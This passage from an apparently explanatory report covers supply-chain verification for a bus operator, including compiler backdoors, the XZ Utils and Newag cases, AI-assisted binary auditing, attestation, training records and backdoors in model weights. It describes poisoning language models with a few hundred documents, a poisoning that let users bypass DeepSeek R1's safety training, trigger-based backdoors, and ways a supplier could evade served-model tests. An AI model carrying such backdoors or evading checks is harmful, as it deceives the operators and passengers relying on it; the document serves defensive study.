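Anyone who now compiles the clean compiler source gets a compiler that contains both routines and puts the secret password into every login program it compiles, even though the login program's source is also clean. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson had built such a compiler. The programmer Russ Cox published its code in 2023, which is only about a hundred lines long. The attack's routines recognise their targets by patterns in the source, so a thorough rewrite of the login program or the compiler could stop them working. A patient analyst could also find them in the compiler's binary.

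Attackers have since tampered with programming tools in less elaborate ways. In 2009 researchers discovered Induc, a virus that altered the standard library of the Delphi programming tool. Every program built with an infected copy of Delphi carried the virus and could infect Delphi on another developer's computer. In 2015 Chinese developers who had downloaded Apple's programming tools from unofficial sites unknowingly put malicious code into their iPhone apps, including WeChat. A bus supplier could also deliver malicious code without knowing it.

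### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. He called the test diverse double-compiling because it uses a second, unrelated compiler and compiles twice.

Say the supplier built the bus software with a compiler whose binary is A, and has handed over that compiler's source, S. The auditors also need an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile S. If T(S) stands for the binary that T produces from S, the procedure is:

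- Stage 1: X = T(S)
- Stage 2: Y = X(S)
- Comparison: is Y identical to A?

X will not be identical to A even if everyone is honest, because T chooses different instructions from A. But X and an honest A are translations of the same source, so they should do the same thing with any input. Given S as input, they should produce the same binary, so X(S) = A(S). An honest A that compiled itself is also identical to A(S), so Y, which is X(S), should match A exactly.

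Now suppose A contains Thompson's routines. T made X from clean source, so X doesn't have the routines and won't insert them into Y. Y will therefore differ from A.

The two stages above assume that A compiled its own source. If the supplier used an older compiler to make A, the auditors compile the older compiler's source in stage 1 and S in stage 2. The compilers must also give the same output every time, and S must not rely on features that T handles differently. The auditors have to trust the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files.

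T can contain backdoors, as long as it translates the source correctly in stage 1 and inserts nothing that would affect stage 2. Auditors can make a correct translation more likely by choosing a T from an unrelated company or country, or one older than the compiler they are testing, since its makers could hardly have targeted source that did not exist yet. They can also repeat the test with several different compilers, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them consistently.

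A match proves, under these assumptions, that S is the source of A. Any backdoor in A must then also be in S, but auditors still have to read S to find it. A mismatch can have a harmless cause. Wheeler's first trial used a small compiler, tcc. The files differed partly because tcc left arbitrary values in two unused bytes of certain stored numbers, and they matched once he had dealt with the differences. He later got a match for GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with Intel's compiler as T. The method also detected a compiler that contained a deliberate backdoor.

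The test requires the compiler's source. Some chips need a compiler from the chip's maker, which may not release the source, so the operator should ask before signing the contract whether the supplier can use an open one such as GCC. Another approach is to build the compiler in steps from a program small enough for one person to check by hand. In 2023 the developers of the Guix operating system built their whole collection of tools this way, starting from a program of 357 bytes. They still ran the process on an ordinary Linux system and used a few existing binaries, so the method still requires trusting some older software.

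### XZ Utils and the release package

All these comparisons assume that the auditors have the right source. In 2024, attackers showed how to hide a backdoor by exploiting differences between the source that people read and the files they build from.

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan started contributing to it in 2021 and gradually gained authority to publish releases, while other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to accept help. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor in two parts.

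The larger part was in the public repository, disguised as test data. A compression tool needs damaged files to test how it handles errors, so nobody expects those files to be readable. The other part was a few lines in a build script called build-to-host.m4. Those lines were only in the release package, which Linux distributors download and compile. When a distributor built the package for certain common systems, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the compression library. On some versions of Linux, the OpenSSH login program loads this library, so anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on the computer without logging in.

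Someone who read the program's ordinary source would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but release packages often contain generated scripts that the repository lacks, so the difference did not stand out.

A reproducible build would not have caught the backdoor if both teams had started from the release package, because both builds would have contained it and their hashes would have matched. A build made directly from the repository would have left it out. Auditors should therefore compare the release package with the repository file by file and build only from files they have reviewed. They can also delete the test data and rebuild. If the finished program changes, the build was using the test data, which it should not need.

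Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by observing the software as it ran. He noticed that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual and used too much processor time, and he traced the delay to the compression library. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

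### Working from the binary alone

A buyer whose supplier refuses to show any source code can still reverse-engineer the binary. *Reveree* (2026) notes that the binary is often all there is to assess.

The analysts first need a copy of the firmware. They may be able to download an update from the supplier's website or read the firmware through a connector on the circuit board that factory technicians use. If not, they unsolder the memory chip and read it with a separate instrument. If the firmware is encrypted, they also need the key, which may be stored in a part of the main chip that blocks outside access. Many investigations end there unless the supplier cooperates. Once the analysts have a readable copy, they use software that recognises common file formats to separate the operating system, the application and the model.

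Next they translate the binary back into something people can read. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps. Turning the raw numbers into processor instructions is straightforward. Turning those instructions into something like the original source is much harder, because the original names are gone, replaced by labels like "FUN_00130550", and the compiler rearranges the code to run faster. It may copy a short function into every place that uses it, or write out a loop as a long series of repeated instructions.

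The results depend heavily on the quality of the tools, called decompilers. Grabowski and colleagues tried three on a 50-megabyte web server written in Go. Radare2, which is free, loaded it in six minutes but produced poor code. Ghidra, a free tool from the NSA, took 40 minutes and couldn't return correct data. IDA Pro, a commercial product, took five minutes, and its output was good enough for a person to analyse.

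Analysts also run the program on a test bench. For the bus unit, they would play recorded street scenes to the camera, imitate the messages on the internal network, and log everything the unit sends. They can also set the clock forward or supply false GPS positions. Running the program and decompiling it work best together. If the decompiled code compares the date with 21 November, the analysts can set the clock to that day and see what happens. Without the decompiled code, they would have no reason to try that date.

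Keeping a copy of each firmware version also lets the analysts compare the firmware from before and after a visit by the supplier's technicians to a bus, so they need to study only what has changed. In Poland, a change of this kind helped to expose a hidden function in passenger trains.

### The Newag trains

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a railway in south-western Poland, ran 11 Impuls 45WE trains made by the Polish company Newag. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the maintenance work, and in 2022 the trains it serviced would not start. Newag said the workshop had damaged them. Then two trains that had not yet gone to SPS failed with the same symptoms.

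SPS hired Jakub Stępniewicz, Sergiusz Bazański and Michał Kowalczyk, three members of the security group Dragon Sector. They had no source code, so they copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it. After two months of analysis they could get the trains running again, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, a summary by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE.

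The engineers had found code that locked a train once it had stood still for ten days, as a train does during a major service. Newag repaired the two trains that had failed before reaching SPS but did not say what it had done. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that when the engineers examined those two trains afterwards, the limit had risen to 21 days. Some trains also had a GPS check that locked them near certain independent workshops. The check was not very precise, and one group of trains shut down while passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, stranding passengers.

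One train, 31WE-015, locked itself every year from 21 November until 1 December, and again from 21 December until 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. The schedule makes sense if the programmer wanted the train to lock from 21 November onwards but tested the day and month separately. A condition such as "day at least 21 and month at least 11" is true on exactly the dates when the train was locked.

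The engineers didn't change the control software, because any change would have required new certification before the trains could return to public tracks. Instead, they unlocked trains by changing values in a separate memory that stores settings. This didn't work for 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the date, so they left it unrepaired. Another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, bypassed the GPS check on its trains by disconnecting the GPS receiver.

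Dragon Sector informed CERT, the Polish government's computer emergency team, in December 2022. According to Gizmodo, CERT thought there was a strong chance that the engineers were right. The engineers went public a year later.

Newag denies that it installed any locks. Its spokesman said in April 2024 that its source code had no such function, and the company has suggested that competitors or hackers tampered with the trains. But Woźniak points out in *Newag admits* that Newag stated in its own lawsuit that the Dragon Sector engineers installed no modified software. This rules out the engineers, though not some unnamed third party. Woźniak adds that a separate computer in the driver's cab displayed a copyright warning if a train moved after 21 days at a standstill, when the lock should have stopped it. An outsider would have had to alter both systems consistently, on trains belonging to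 several railways. After Newag's own repair, the lock's limit also rose from ten days to 21. Together, this evidence makes the engineers' account much more plausible than Newag's.

A court could test part of Newag's denial with a reproducible build. If independent experts built the program from Newag's source and got a binary identical to the one on the trains, the locks would have to be in the source. If the rebuilt program matched except for the locks, somebody must have added them outside the source that Newag disclosed. The experts would then need the company's build and maintenance records to find out who did.

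Newag has sued SPS and the three engineers. According to iFixit, it is claiming 6.45 million złoty (about $1.7 million) in Warsaw for copyright violation and unfair competition, and 5.1 million złoty in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the trains' downtime. The first hearing in Warsaw was on 28 August 2024, and the judge rejected Newag's request to close the trial to the public. iFixit's later account of the two cases reports no ruling in either.

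The copyright dispute matters to anyone who wants to examine a product without the supplier's permission. The EU's Court of Justice held in Top System (2021) that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, and may disable a function that stops the program working properly. Newag argues that the engineers corrected no error, since they changed only a stored value, and therefore had no need to decompile anything. This argument is weak because they could not have known which value to change without analysing the program. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) also argues that only an authorised holder of the software may decompile it, and that Koleje Dolnośląskie never bought a licence for the control system. An operator that has negotiated permission to reverse-engineer should therefore also get a licence for all the vehicle's software, and both should cover its contractors.

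### AI models and binaries

Kowalczyk later worked with the software company Quesma on BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI models can find backdoors without seeing the source. The team added backdoors by hand to several open-source programs, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses, and then compiled the programs. It gave each model the binary and free tools such as Ghidra. In most tasks the model had to give the exact location of the backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues say a skilled person could have spotted the backdoors fairly easily.

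One backdoor made the web server run any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. It searched the text in the files for suspicious words without success, then listed the libraries that could start other programs. That led it to the right function, which it decompiled. It then checked that the server used the function.

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on a seven-line backdoor in the program that assigns addresses. The backdoor ran any command it received in a certain kind of network message. The model found the right function and identified that it ran commands. But the genuine program sometimes runs scripts too, so the model treated the function as legitimate without checking where the command came from.

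Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% on its highest reasoning setting but only 9% on its standard one, so an auditor who saves money on computing may miss most of the backdoors the model could find. Models have improved quickly, from 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 49% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Newer models probably do better.

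False alarms were a bigger problem. Grabowski and colleagues report that models flagged a backdoor or other problem in 28% of the tests on clean binaries. Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how a server supposedly ran commands from one of its settings, but in the source code the server only read the setting as a number. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a false-alarm rate of 17%. At that rate, a bus unit with 300 separate programs would produce about 50 false alarms, and an expert might need days to dismiss each one.

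GPT-5.2-Codex on its highest setting raised no false alarms, but the test was too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if all 33 tasks had been clean binaries, a model with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have had about a one in twenty chance of raising none. The team thinks a practical tool needs a rate below 0.001%.

BinaryAudit may also overstate the models' ability because its programs are well known. A model trained on a program's public source code can recognise the program instead of analysing it, according to *SRE-Bench*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab. To prevent this, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging 16,900 lines, and added 44 techniques to obstruct analysis. They made 262 binaries from these and set 1,572 tasks. The best of five leading models scored 61.4% on average and completely solved 31.5%. The tasks test whether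 a model understands a program, not whether it can find a backdoor, so the scores are not comparable with BinaryAudit's.

DAPLab also found that the models did about equally well no matter how heavily the compiler had rearranged the code, although rearrangement makes analysis harder for people. The lab suspects that the models rely more on familiar patterns than on working out what the code does. A supplier could exploit this by making a backdoor resemble a normal function, as happened by accident with the address-assigning program.

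An AI model that flags a possible backdoor can save an analyst weeks if it gives an exact location to check, but a clean report from the model is much less useful. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a binary contains a backdoor, a clean report from a model that finds 46% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm would lower that estimate only to about 6%.

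## Signatures, attestation and training records

Matching a binary to its source checks only one unit on one day. The operator has four hundred buses, and the supplier may send them new software over the mobile link for fifteen years. Signatures and attestation let the operator confirm that every bus runs the version the auditors examined, and check again after each update. Developers can use some of the same methods on AI models.

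### How a digital signature works

A published hash gives little protection if an intruder breaks into the supplier's website and replaces both the file and its hash. A digital signature avoids this by using a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every unit at the factory. To sign an update, the supplier computes the update's hash and combines it with the private key. The unit then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the update.

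In RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third, d. Ignoring padding, the signature on a hash h is s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" is the remainder after division by n. The keys are chosen so that s^e mod n gives h again. With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the signature on a hash of 4 is 4^7 mod 33 = 16. To check it, the recipient computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker changes the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires d. Anyone can work out d from the prime factors of n. These are easy to find for 33, but nobody is known to have found them for the numbers of over 600 digits that real systems use.

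A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this file, but not who that person was or what the file does.

### Secure boot

Secure boot checks each program that helps to start a device before letting it run. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes how this works in ordinary PCs. The firmware holds a deny list and an allow list, both of which can contain hashes and the public certificates of signing keys. It first blocks any program that matches the deny list, then allows those that match the allow list and blocks the rest. Once the firmware has approved the program that loads the operating system, that program continues the checks.

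A key exchange key authorises changes to the lists, and a single platform key authorises changes to the key exchange keys. The computer's manufacturer normally sets the platform key and so has final control over what the machine will run. PC owners can install their own keys instead, and a bus operator could ask for the same right in its contract.

The NSA also describes several failures. Some manufacturers shipped computers with test keys still installed, although the private halves of some of those keys had leaked. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in a genuine Windows start-up program, and infected machines still reported that secure boot was active. Many devices did not have room for all the deny-list entries needed to block every vulnerable version of the program.

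An old, properly signed version with a known flaw can be as useful to an attacker as a forged one. A bus unit can use a version counter that only goes up to reject older software, even if the signature is valid. The NSA advises buyers to check on delivery that secure boot is switched on and enforcing, and that no test keys are present.

### Measured boot

Measured boot records which programs ran but blocks none of them. It keeps the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. Each program in the starting sequence hashes the next one before handing over control, and sends that hash to the chip. The chip then updates a register:

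new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero, so the bus unit's three main components give:

- R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(firmware))
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(application code))
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(model))

As a toy example with two-digit numbers, suppose the hashes of the firmware, application code and model are 41, 07 and 63. The chip starts at 00, appends each hash to its current value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The firmware's hash makes 0041, which leaves 41. The application code's hash then makes 4107, which leaves 33, and the model's makes 3363, which leaves a final value of 65.

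If someone changes only the application code, its hash might become 08. The register then goes from 41 to 34 and ends at 68. Loading the original files in a different order, with the model before the application code, gives 80.

In this toy version, malicious code could repair the register by reporting a fourth component with the hash 55, because 6855 leaves a remainder of 65. A typical real register holds 256 bits, so finding a component that repairs it would take about 2^256 attempts. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that this is why software cannot remove a measurement once the chip has recorded it.

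Malicious code could get round this if it could reset the TPM and then send it the hashes of clean files. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), an industry standard for PCs, therefore forbids resetting the TPM without also restarting the main processor.

The first code that runs is harder to check, because no earlier program measures it. The standard treats this code as "implicitly trusted" and allows only the manufacturer to change it. An untrusted supplier could write this code to send the chip the hash of clean firmware and then start a different version. To detect this, auditors would have to read the memory chips of a few units directly.

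### Checking the buses remotely

The operator can collect these measurements over the network by remote attestation. The internet's main standards body describes three roles in IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier assesses the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For the buses, the operator's server could take both of the last two roles:

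1. The server sends the unit a new random number.
2. The unit's TPM signs that number together with the register value, using a key that should never leave the chip.
3. The unit returns the signature and a log of every component's hash, in order.
4. The server checks the signature and the random number, so the unit cannot pass off an old answer as a new one.
5. The server repeats the register calculation with the hashes in the log and compares the result with the signed value.
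6. The server compares each hash with a list of approved versions.

On the bus with changed application code, the signed value is 68, and the log lists the second component's hash as 08 instead of 07. Malware could change the hash in the log to 07, but the server would then calculate 65, which doesn't match the signed 68. The operator can keep that bus in the depot. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out a workflow of this kind for network equipment.

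The result depends on who wrote the list of approved versions. Under a draft standard summarised in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a verifier needs trusted reference values, and for most products the obvious source is the supplier. If the operator uses the supplier's values, it learns only that the bus runs the software the supplier intended. If it takes the hashes from the binary its own auditors have examined, it can confirm that the bus runs that binary.

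The measurements can also miss some changes. The engineers who unlocked the Newag trains changed stored settings but not the program, so a hash of the program would have stayed the same. The PC standard has separate registers for settings, and the operator should insist that the bus unit measure its settings too. Boot measurements also stay the same if an attacker takes over a program in memory after it has started.

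### SolarWinds and the signing key

If the supplier holds the signing key, a malicious update from the supplier passes every check described so far. Secure boot accepts the signature, the TPM records the new hash, and the operator's server finds that hash on the supplier's list of official releases.

An attacker inside the supplier's systems can get the same result without stealing the key. At SolarWinds, intruders swapped a source file before the company's release process signed the program. SolarWinds therefore signed the backdoored update itself and distributed it through its normal channel from March 2020, and customers who checked the signature found it valid.

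The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, looked for security tools, and disguised its messages as the product's ordinary traffic. The security company FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The malicious LiteLLM release of 2026 also carried valid signatures, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

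An operator can reduce the supplier's power by requiring two signatures, one from the supplier and one made with the operator's key. The supplier then can't change the buses on its own, and the auditors have time to compare the new version with the old one. But urgent repairs also have to wait for the second signature.

The supplier could also send a special version to one city and the normal version to everyone else. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The log is a public list of releases that people can add to but not alter unnoticed, because each new summary of the list depends on the hashes of all earlier entries. The bus unit accepts an update only with proof that the update's hash is in the log. The Go programming language has used such a log for its packages since 2019. A supplier can still publish a malicious update, but the log keeps lasting evidence of it, and any customer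 can ask why only one city received a release.

### Trusting the security chip

Remote attestation works only if the TPM keeps its signing key secret and accurately records what it receives. The chip's manufacturer normally vouches for the key by signing a certificate, so the operator has to trust that company too.

Physical attacks have weakened the case for this trust. By attaching equipment to the connections between chips, researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from security hardware or made it produce false attestations for software that was not running. In 2025 several teams did this with modern server processors, some using inexpensive parts. Chip companies often respond that they never promised protection against someone with physical access. That is reasonable for a server in a locked building, but the bus unit's supplier had physical access to every unit in its factory.

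Attestation is therefore much better at detecting tampering by an outsider who attacks the buses over the network than tampering by the company that built them. A security chip from an unrelated manufacturer helps somewhat, but the supplier still designs the board and decides what gets sent to the chip.

### Signed weights and safe file formats

Developers can sign weights like any other file. But a model usually comes with additional files containing settings that affect its behaviour, such as how to scale the camera image or the confidence level at which the bus brakes. If the supplier signed only the weights, an intruder could raise that level from 60% to 99% without invalidating the signature. The supplier should therefore hash every file the model needs and sign the complete list of hashes.

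Some model formats can also contain code that runs on the computer that loads the file. For years, many developers saved models in one such format, Python's pickle. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code this way. A safer format, safetensors, contains a description of each table of weights (its name, size and position in the file) followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers and runs nothing from the file.

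The operator can require such a format, or convert the weights on an isolated computer before using them. This removes the risk from loading the file, but a backdoor in the weights survives conversion, and backdoored weights can have a valid signature.

### What training records can show

To learn where the weights came from, the operator needs records of the training data and each training step. Existing software can log these details automatically. The supplier must keep the records during training because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can reconstruct them by rerunning the training.

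The records should include a hash of each dataset. If the supplier hands over these hashes as soon as training ends, investigators can tell if it later gives them a cleaned-up copy of the data. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from, and tamper-proof logs of activity on the developer's systems.

Auditors can check parts of the record against each other. For example, if the log lists 200 hours on eight chips, but a trial run suggests that training on the listed data would take 2,000 hours, the record is wrong or incomplete.

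An accurate record can still describe poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. If a dataset of 100 million documents contained 250 such documents, auditors who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one.

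The developer may not know that its training data was poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 learned from it a way for users to bypass its safety training. DeepSeek might honestly have listed the source as just "public code", which would not have revealed the malicious text.

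### Why retraining gives different weights

An outsider who wants to repeat the training usually lacks the data, the hardware or the money. Even with all three, the new weights will normally differ from the originals because of rounding differences between runs.

A difference between the weights from two training runs is not evidence of tampering, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition, so it ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums between thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences grow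 over thousands or millions of steps.

Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, though this slows training somewhat. With identical chips, software and settings, a second team may then get identical weights. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got identical weights on different types of graphics chip. Their method calculates with extra precision and records how to round borderline numbers. They tested it on an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. A pedestrian detector can be about that size, so an operator could reasonably ask for repeatable training, although this would be much harder for the largest models.

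### Proofs of training

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced "proof of learning", a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data was used between saves. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved weights, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next saved version.

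Training records are evidence that the developer did the training it describes. To check them, the verifier needs the data and suitable hardware, and has to repeat perhaps a few per cent of the work. The developer has to store many copies of the model. The weak point is the margin the verifier allows for rounding differences. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues exploited this margin to make false proofs that passed verification and took less computing than honest training.

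Checking a sample of training intervals can also miss tampering. If a supplier trained a backdoor into the model during one of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who checked 50 at random would have a 5% chance of picking that one. The verifier would have to repeat nearly all of the training to be confident of catching it.

A cryptographic proof can cover every step of training. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to its dataset, then proves that the stated training procedure produces the model's weights from that data. A "zero-knowledge" proof does this without revealing the data, which suits a supplier that wants to protect trade secrets. The verifier has to trust the cryptography but not the supplier's computers.

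The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second.

Cesarano and Monperrus favour starting with hashes, which can cover the preparation of the data and the conversion of the finished weights, so that only the training itself needs verifying in another way. One candidate is secure hardware that signs a statement about the program it ran. This needs far less computation than a cryptographic proof but relies on the chip being secure. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, neither such hardware nor statistical comparisons between repeated runs yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

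Even a perfect training proof shows only that certain data and steps produced the weights. If the supplier included a thousand street photographs that teach the model to ignore people beside a particular poster, the proof will confirm that the model was trained on them. Somebody still has to examine the data or the model to find the backdoor.

### A gate for models

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a way for an organisation to use all this evidence when it takes in an outside model. They list six claims about training, covering the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, and the run's times, logs and output files. Another six claims, about the release, cover the model's identity, its file format, any bundled code, security scan results, basic test results, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

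The supplier signs the training claims together with the hash of the model file, so that nobody can attach the paperwork of a well-documented model to a different one. The release claims go into an AI-BOM, along with signatures and scan reports. An automatic gate checks each model before it reaches the organisation's systems. The gate rejects unsafe file formats, verifies any signatures, scans the accompanying software, and can also use reports from a monitored trial run. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

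In one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public website, in a file format that can run code when loaded. A gate that screens models before use quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can then ask for a signature or repackage the weights in a safe format. If the model's files try to open a network connection during an isolated trial run, the gate blocks the model. Models that pass still receive only the permissions they need.

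Tan and colleagues describe planned experiments but report no measurements yet. The scheme should work well against careless packaging and mixed-up files. It protects less against an untrusted supplier, which can sign all twelve claims even if they are false, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need separate tests. But the signed claims would give the buyer specific statements to check, and a false one would be useful evidence in a contract dispute.

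### AI coding assistants that don't check

Making the gate automatic matters because programmers increasingly let AI assistants install software. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether the assistants look at signatures and similar evidence first.

Shan took six real research-software projects and made nine versions of each. Some versions contained a valid signature, a parts list, a signed statement about how the software was built, or a file naming the project's official channels. Others had a signature or statement from the wrong issuer, and one version of each project was an unmodified control. Shan then had three models install the projects, both with and without a step that asked for approval before every command. Shan scored the models on the commands and files recorded in the computer's logs, not on the models' own accounts of what they had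 done.

In nine of the 1,920 main trials (0.5%), an assistant opened some of this evidence before installing the software or ending the session. All nine involved Claude Sonnet 5. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature in those trials or in 194 additional ones with three other models, so none could have noticed a wrong issuer. More expensive models did no better. Claude Fable 5 cost about $1 per trial, compared with about 10 cents for Sonnet, and opened nothing in 50 trials.

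The test was artificial in some ways. The assistants had no network connection, so most installations failed because other packages were missing, and a script approved every request. Shan used one fixed prompt, and an explicit instruction to verify signatures might have changed the results a great deal. Shan also didn't compare the assistants with human programmers, who may seldom check signatures either. In an earlier survey of 30 such projects, Shan had found signed releases in only two, so people and models rarely have signatures to check.

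Shan sensibly concludes that the program running the assistant should do the checking. Checking a signature takes no judgement, and a bus operator wouldn't rely on the braking model to decide whether to verify its own update. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that most proposed defences for coding agents depend on a model's judgement. The bus operator should ask its supplier whether such agents install software on the supplier's build computers, and whether an automatic check can block those installations.

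### Is the served model the promised one?

Some products send users' questions to a model on the supplier's servers. The bus supplier might offer mechanics a chat assistant and promise that it runs a particular open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The operator has no file to hash, and the supplier could substitute a cheaper or altered model at any time.

A service's behaviour can change between versions. In a 2023 study that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. An operator that had tested only the older version would have been relying on outdated results.

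A statistical test can compare the service with a reference copy that the operator runs itself. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies will often give different answers to the same question. The auditor therefore collects many answers from each and measures how alike they are. Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. The difference score is

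D = A + B − 2C

Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the service gives each answer half the time. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Then A = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, B = 0.5 and C = 0.5, so D = 0.08. If the two had the same probabilities, D would be zero apart from chance.

To test whether chance could explain the score, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If only three of the thousand random splits give a score as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

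Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a test of this kind in 2024 on commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared longer answers character by character, and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Such a difference doesn't prove cheating, because many services round the weights to save memory, which changes the answers slightly, and different software or hidden instructions can have the same effect. A positive result is a reason to ask the supplier what it changed.

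A supplier that expects the test could try to evade it by sending recognisable test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts and realistic questions. The supplier could also use the substitute for only one question in twenty, which would make the difference much smaller, so the auditor would need far more answers. If the service reveals the model's probabilities for each word, the auditor can compare those directly and needs fewer answers, but many services hide them.

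The test also requires a trustworthy reference copy. If the supplier keeps the model's weights secret, the operator can only save the model's answers when it approves the service and check later whether they have changed. This comparison would miss a backdoor that was present from the start, because both sets of answers would come from a model that contained it. It would also miss a backdoor added later that responded only to a rare trigger, because the two versions would behave identically on every question the auditor was likely to ask.

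## Searching a model's weights for backdoors

An auditor who has a model's weights can search them for backdoors that comparing answers would miss. A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, and nobody can read weights like source code, so auditors have to look for indirect traces. Some methods need hundreds of other models for comparison, while others need only the weights file.

### How a backdoor fits into a working model

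Suppose the bus supplier pastes a yellow square beside the pedestrians in 1,000 of its two million training photographs and labels those photographs "no person". The model then learns to detect people except when they are beside a yellow square.

In a very simplified version, the model computes

score = P − 10 × max(0, S − 0.9)

P is the evidence for a person and S is how closely the image resembles the trigger, both between 0 and 1. The unit brakes if the score is above 0.5. For an ordinary photograph with P = 0.94 and S = 0.3, the second part is zero, so the score is 0.94. With the yellow square, S rises to 1, the model subtracts 1, and the score falls to −0.06. If the operator tests the model on 10,000 photographs without the square, S never exceeds 0.9, so the accuracy is the same as a clean model's. In a real model, the accuracy may change slightly, and the exception involves thousands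 of weights that also have other functions.

Language models can also have backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a learned instruction to perform the attacker's chosen action whenever a certain phrase appears. A malware scanner won't find it, because the model file contains no malicious code.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants of the backdoor attack. The trigger can be something that occurs naturally, such as a red car, in which case the attacker changes only the photographs' labels. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without retraining the model, or change the network's structure. An auditor can detect a changed structure fairly easily by comparing it with the published design.

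### The TrojAI programme

Reese and many of the co-authors worked on TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020 IARPA paid several teams to develop software that finds backdoors in finished models, and it published the final report in January 2026.

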